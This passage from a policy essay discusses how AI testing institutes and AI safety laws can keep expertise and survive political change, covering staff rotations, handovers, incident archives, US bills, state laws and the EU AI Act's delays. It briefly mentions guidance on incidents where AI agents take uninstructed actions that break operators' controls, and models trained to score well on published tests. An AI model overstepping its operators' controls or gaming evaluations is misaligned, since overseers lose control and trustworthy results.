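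Pacification went better after 1968, but longer tours may have had little to do with it. The Viet Cong had lost many of their fighters in the Tet Offensive that year, and the local militias were getting better weapons. The main measure of progress also relied on advisers' ratings of their own districts. No study appears to have compared districts whose advisers stayed with districts whose advisers left after a year.

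The Afghanistan-Pakistan Hands programme, which Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, started in 2009, was more ambitious. Officers committed to several years of work on the region. They learned Dari, Pashto or Urdu, served for about a year in the field, took a related job at home, and then went back. If half the people in the field are on a first one-year tour and half on a second, average experience is

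½ × 6 + ½ × (12 + 6) = 12 months.

That equals the average under continuous two-year tours, although nobody is away for more than a year at a time. Some of what an officer learns in the first year will be out of date by the second, and much of the rest is useful only if the officer returns to the same place and people.

In practice, the armed services often undermined the design. Within months, Mullen complained that they were not consistently sending their best officers. Participants reported being put in staff jobs where they hardly used the language they had learned. They also said that some of their colleagues had not volunteered and that promotion boards favoured officers with conventional careers. The Army had made the same mistake with its advisers in Vietnam. An organisation that asks people to stay in an unusual job has to reward them, or the ambitious ones will avoid it.

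AI institutes could copy the Pentagon's repeat tours for less money, since their staff would not need language training. UK AISI already has a director who helped set it up and later came back. A tester who spends two years at an institute, two at a company and two more at the institute would return with fresh knowledge of models and some memory of the institute's past. But she would also have friends, and perhaps shares, at a company whose models she now has to test, so the institute would need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

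### Time in post, pay and fixed terms

Britain has tried to slow job-hopping among its senior officials. Since 2022 the government has expected people newly appointed to most senior civil service jobs to stay for three years by default. The expectation is generally not part of the contract, so an official who finds a better job can still leave. A binding rule would keep some people in jobs they do badly and might push good officials out of government.

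Specialist pay addresses the cause of turnover more directly than a minimum stay does. If officials have to change jobs to get a raise, a minimum stay costs them money, and a supplement attached to the post removes that penalty. Departments have been able to pay such supplements to senior officials on important projects since 2013, and UK AISI's technical allowance works in a similar way. The cost is visible and easy to attack, because colleagues on the ordinary scale may earn half as much. It is unclear how much either remedy has lengthened stays.

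A fixed term could also give the head of an institute some protection from politics. American presidential elections come every four years, so any five-year term runs past at least one. Lewis found that the few federal programmes with fixed-term heads scored higher, which is somewhat encouraging.

A fixed term offers little protection if the president can dismiss the official at any time. Congress set a ten-year limit for FBI directors in 1976, long enough to outlast a two-term president, but did not restrict dismissal. Bill Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993, and Donald Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017. Christopher Wray resigned in January 2025, more than two years early, after Trump had said he would replace him. Limits on dismissal would make the term a real constraint, but they could also leave an elected president stuck for years with a director who opposes the policy voters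 chose.

### Handovers

Overlapping appointments cost less than persuading people to stay. Suppose that each new jobholder learns a fraction h of whatever undocumented knowledge the previous one had inherited. After n handovers the fraction that survives is

hⁿ.

With one-year terms, a post changes hands nine times in ten years. If each handover preserves 80 percent of the knowledge, 13 percent of the original is left at the end. With two-year terms, the post changes hands four times and 41 percent is left.

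Raising h, the share of knowledge that survives each handover, from 80 to 89 percent preserves about as much knowledge as doubling the length of every appointment. Doubling appointments halves the number of handovers, which has the same effect as replacing h with its square root, and the square root of 80 percent is about 89 percent. A month in which the old and new jobholders work side by side adds about 4 percent to the salary cost of a two-year post. It is a guess that a month would be enough to raise h to 89 percent, but testing it would be cheap.

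The formula overstates the loss when other colleagues also remember, and understates it if the knowledge the successor needs is lost first. An outgoing official and a successor also cannot overlap if the post stays empty. The American institute has had no permanent director since July 2026, so the next one will have to learn from the staff. A sudden dismissal also prevents an overlap, which is a reason for every director to have a deputy who knows the job.

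### What records can hold

Staff can keep a decision log so that the reasons for their decisions aren't forgotten. For each important decision, they record what they chose, which options they rejected, what evidence they had, who disagreed, and what would change their minds. An evaluator can write an entry in half an hour. The log also makes a later reversal easier to judge, because successors can check whether the original reason still holds.

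The hard part of keeping a log of past lessons is getting people to read it. In 2002, congressional auditors found that NASA's managers did not routinely use the agency's database of lessons from past projects, and NASA's inspector general reached much the same conclusion ten years later. Managers under pressure will seldom search an archive in case someone once had a similar problem. A log is more likely to be useful if people are required to consult it when they design a test or approve a model.

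NASA has had more success with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. To encourage reporting, the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Analysts read the reports and send out warnings, so busy pilots don't have to search the reports themselves.

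AI has the beginnings of such an archive. On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that break their operators' controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that developers should report these incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. CAISSI had published no new model evaluation since July, so it could evidently still issue guidance when it could not, or did not, issue findings.

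The same document advises developers to preserve the model and the environment in which an incident happened, to the extent that investigators need them. This may be its most valuable advice for institutional memory. Like the old samples of Fogbank, a preserved model can be studied to answer questions that its makers did not think to ask. The drawbacks are the storage required and the risk that someone steals a model that is still dangerous.

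Congress is considering several other archives. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill for a voluntary national database of AI flaws and another for standard templates that developers could use to document their models. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. The board could not enforce its recommendations, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. As in aviation, the idea is that people will be more honest with an investigator who cannot punish them.

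Published test methods and old versions of policies are the most durable records, because thousands of people can keep copies. But once a test is published, companies can train their models to do well on it. An institute can reduce this problem by publishing the method, the scoring rules and the known faults while keeping the actual tasks secret.

None of these records holds all of an experienced tester's tacit knowledge. She can write that a result looked suspicious, but often cannot explain why, and she cannot pass on her colleagues' trust in writing. To keep this kind of knowledge, an institute needs people who work together for a while, and the log mainly helps newcomers find out whom to ask.

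### Which agencies and programmes survive

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis found that 62 percent of the American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated. Agencies were most at risk after an election brought their opponents to power. In later work he found that agencies lasted longer if Congress had insulated them from presidential control, for instance by putting a commission with fixed terms in charge. Congress may insulate mainly the agencies that have strong support, so the insulation may not have caused all of the difference.

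Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003 in *After Enactment* (2010). They found that Congress was more likely to end or cut a programme created by a Congress with a different partisan make-up. A statute therefore does not guarantee that a programme will last, and a law that one party passes just before losing its majority is at risk from the start.

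Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines what happens to reforms after they pass. Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, lasted because too many businesses and passengers had something to lose from going back. The old regulator had closed, new airlines had entered the market, and the established ones had rebuilt their routes. In 1986 Congress removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. No organised group depended on the simpler tax code, while many wanted their tax breaks back, and over the following years Congress gave in. Patashnik argues that a policy survives if people reorganise their lives or businesses around it, and that its legal form matters less than who would fight for it.

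An institute that tests AI models has few defenders. The public does not notice when a test finds nothing, and companies may be ambivalent about being examined. Mandatory audits would have more, since every audit firm would have a reason to keep them. But the firms would have the same reason to defend audits that had become an expensive formality.

### A legal basis for CAISSI

CAISI has survived one change of party in the White House without any of these protections. The executive branch created it, and it "lacks a formal authorization from Congress", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a commerce secretary could reorganise or close it.

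Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would change that. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains the main text, before members' smaller additions, so readers can compare the bill's provisions with what happened to the institute.

| What happened | What the bill provides | Would it have prevented this? |
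|---|---|---|
| Two changes of name | A name in statute | Yes, unless Congress agreed |
| A director removed after four days | A first director within three months; no fixed term and no limit on dismissal | No |
| A halt to published evaluations | The director "may" publish them | Probably not |
| Officials asked to report to the White House | The centre belongs to NIST; the director takes part in White House discussions of AI policy | A formal transfer, yes; informal reporting, no |
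| A budget of $10 million | Up to $20 million a year | Only if Congress also voted the money |
| Pay far below that of companies | Up to 15 experts on special salaries, capped at the vice president's | In part |

The bill guards better against the least harmful changes, such as the new names, than against a halt to publication, which did the most harm. A director with the legal right to publish could cite that right if a White House official objected, but the commerce secretary could then replace the director. A duty to publish within a fixed time, with exceptions for dangerous details, would be much harder to evade.

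The bill would protect the institute's relationships with companies better than its independence. Information that companies share would be exempt from disclosure, and no government could use it to regulate them. These rules would make voluntary testing more attractive to companies, and they should survive a change of director. But if a test revealed a serious danger, regulators could not act on that information.

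Two provisions seem to work against the aim of permanence. The section would expire five years after enactment. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to report each year on recruitment and retention, and it suggests temporary rotations from other agencies and companies as a solution. The bill is also inconsistent about the institute's name, which is the Center for AI Security and Innovation in the main text but still has "Standards" in place of "Security" in the table of contents. Either version would return the initials to CAISI and would be the institute's third change of name.

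The committee disagreed mainly about money, and hardly along party lines. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 specialists. At 30 percent annual turnover, an institute with 15 specialists would lose four or five a year, so the limit could matter as much as the budget.

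Committee approval has not led to a vote of the full House. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) says that Obernolte and Lori Trahan split a 269-page draft into 11 bills because the full draft might have gone to eight committees. In September, Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report from late November, says that House Republicans still wanted to pass the package, which includes $100 million a year for the institute until 2029, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

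Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again. That would take time, but the work of Berry, Burden and Howell suggests that a hurried vote is not obviously better. A unanimous committee vote is a good sign that both parties would defend the institute, and a law passed by the next Congress, which would have to live with it, may last longer than one passed in the final weeks of the old majority. Another bill, S. 3952 in the Senate, has a part on a federal AI centre, and its text is on GovInfo.

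One bill would give the lasting role to the NSA instead of CAISSI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA for 30 days before release, and the agency could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations, but could release a model if the government missed its deadline. An understaffed agency could therefore lose its power over a model by being slow. The bill would make testing a permanent requirement but might leave CAISSI's role optional, even though CAISSI has the longest record of testing.

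### State laws and attempts to override them

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has its own frontier AI safety law, SB 315.

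SB 53 requires a company to keep a framework and a record of changes to it, but does not stop the company from changing its contents. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A law barring the company from dropping the pledge would have been a much stronger remedy, but legislators would have needed to know that the pledge was right.

A duty is more likely to last if several states impose it. A company that operates nationally has to comply with the strictest state law, so the duty disappears in practice only when every state that imposes it repeals it. If each of three states had a 20 percent chance of repealing its law over some period, and the chances were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 0.2³, or less than 1 percent. This calculation does not hold if a single federal statute can override all three laws at once, an idea Congress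 has returned to repeatedly.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. The administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, starting with an executive order from Trump in December 2025. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws such as Colorado's where they conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast.

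The FRONTIER Act takes a narrower approach. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state safety laws. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized" under the earlier draft. Her November outline would turn the provision into a minimum standard. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him.

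At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that conflicting state rules are a burden, especially for small companies, and that some may withdraw from the most difficult states. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who objected to a proposed three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's point about small companies is fair but applies poorly to these laws, whose heaviest duties fall on a handful of very large developers. For them, the main burden of 50 sets of rules would be legal work. A federal minimum would keep the state laws as a safeguard, while a federal maximum would make all protection depend on one statute that a later Congress could weaken.

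### A European statute changes its dates

The European Union changed its AI Act, a statute that binds 27 countries, before some of the act's most important duties had begun. Developers and users of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to comply from 2 August 2026. Makers of products with AI built into them, such as medical devices, were due to comply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The resulting law, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

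Companies that prepared early may be slower to do so next time. Still, the episode compares well with the revocation of Biden's order on AI. The change took eight months, during which the Commission had to give its reasons and the European Parliament and member governments had to agree. Most of the duties are still in the law, with new dates, and the omnibus added bans on AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. It did not postpone the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had already begun in August 2025 and matter more for catastrophic risk.

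A statute can make policy change slow and public, which gives people who know why the policy exists a chance to explain it, but it evidently cannot guarantee that the policy will stay the same. In this case the delay may have been right, because enforcing a rule before anyone has defined how to comply with it mostly produces paperwork.

### The price of durability

Measures that protect good policies also protect bad ones. If Congress had put Biden's computing threshold into a statute in 2023, agencies might now be collecting reports on the wrong models and would need a new law to stop. An institute with a permanent director and method could spend years on a test that no longer measures anything. The Army's doctrine in Vietnam was extremely durable, and its durability harmed nearly everybody.

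Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, praised the FRONTIER Act for setting a goal in law, adequately reducing catastrophic risk, without prescribing one way to test for it. The government would license competing organisations to check developers and could withdraw the licence of any organisation whose checks failed. Fathom developed this model and has an interest in its success, but its distinction between goals and methods is a good one. Obernolte's bill also keeps its technical definitions out of the statute. The institute would have 180 days to define which AI systems the law covers and could update the definition later.

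Legislators can also set a law to expire on a certain date unless they renew it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that the audit duties and the freeze on state laws in the June draft would have ended after three years. An expiry date forces them to reconsider a law when they know more, and it can win over legislators who would not vote for a permanent one.

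But laws also expire for reasons unrelated to their merits. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025. The administration and many members of both parties wanted to renew it, but Congress was deadlocked over funding the government, and the law remained lapsed for six weeks. If a good law has an 80 percent chance of renewal each time, one that expires every three years has a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of lasting through its twelfth year, and one that expires every five years has a 64 percent chance (0.8²).

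A compulsory review without automatic expiry avoids most of this danger. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and the law remains in force if the legislature does nothing. However, legislators can ignore the recommendation, so a mistake may survive several reviews. That risk is acceptable for an institute's existence or a duty to report accidents, which are useful under almost any view of AI and slow to rebuild. A short expiry date is safer for a computing threshold or a list of required tests, because either one does harm for as long as it is wrong and is easy to adopt again if it expires.
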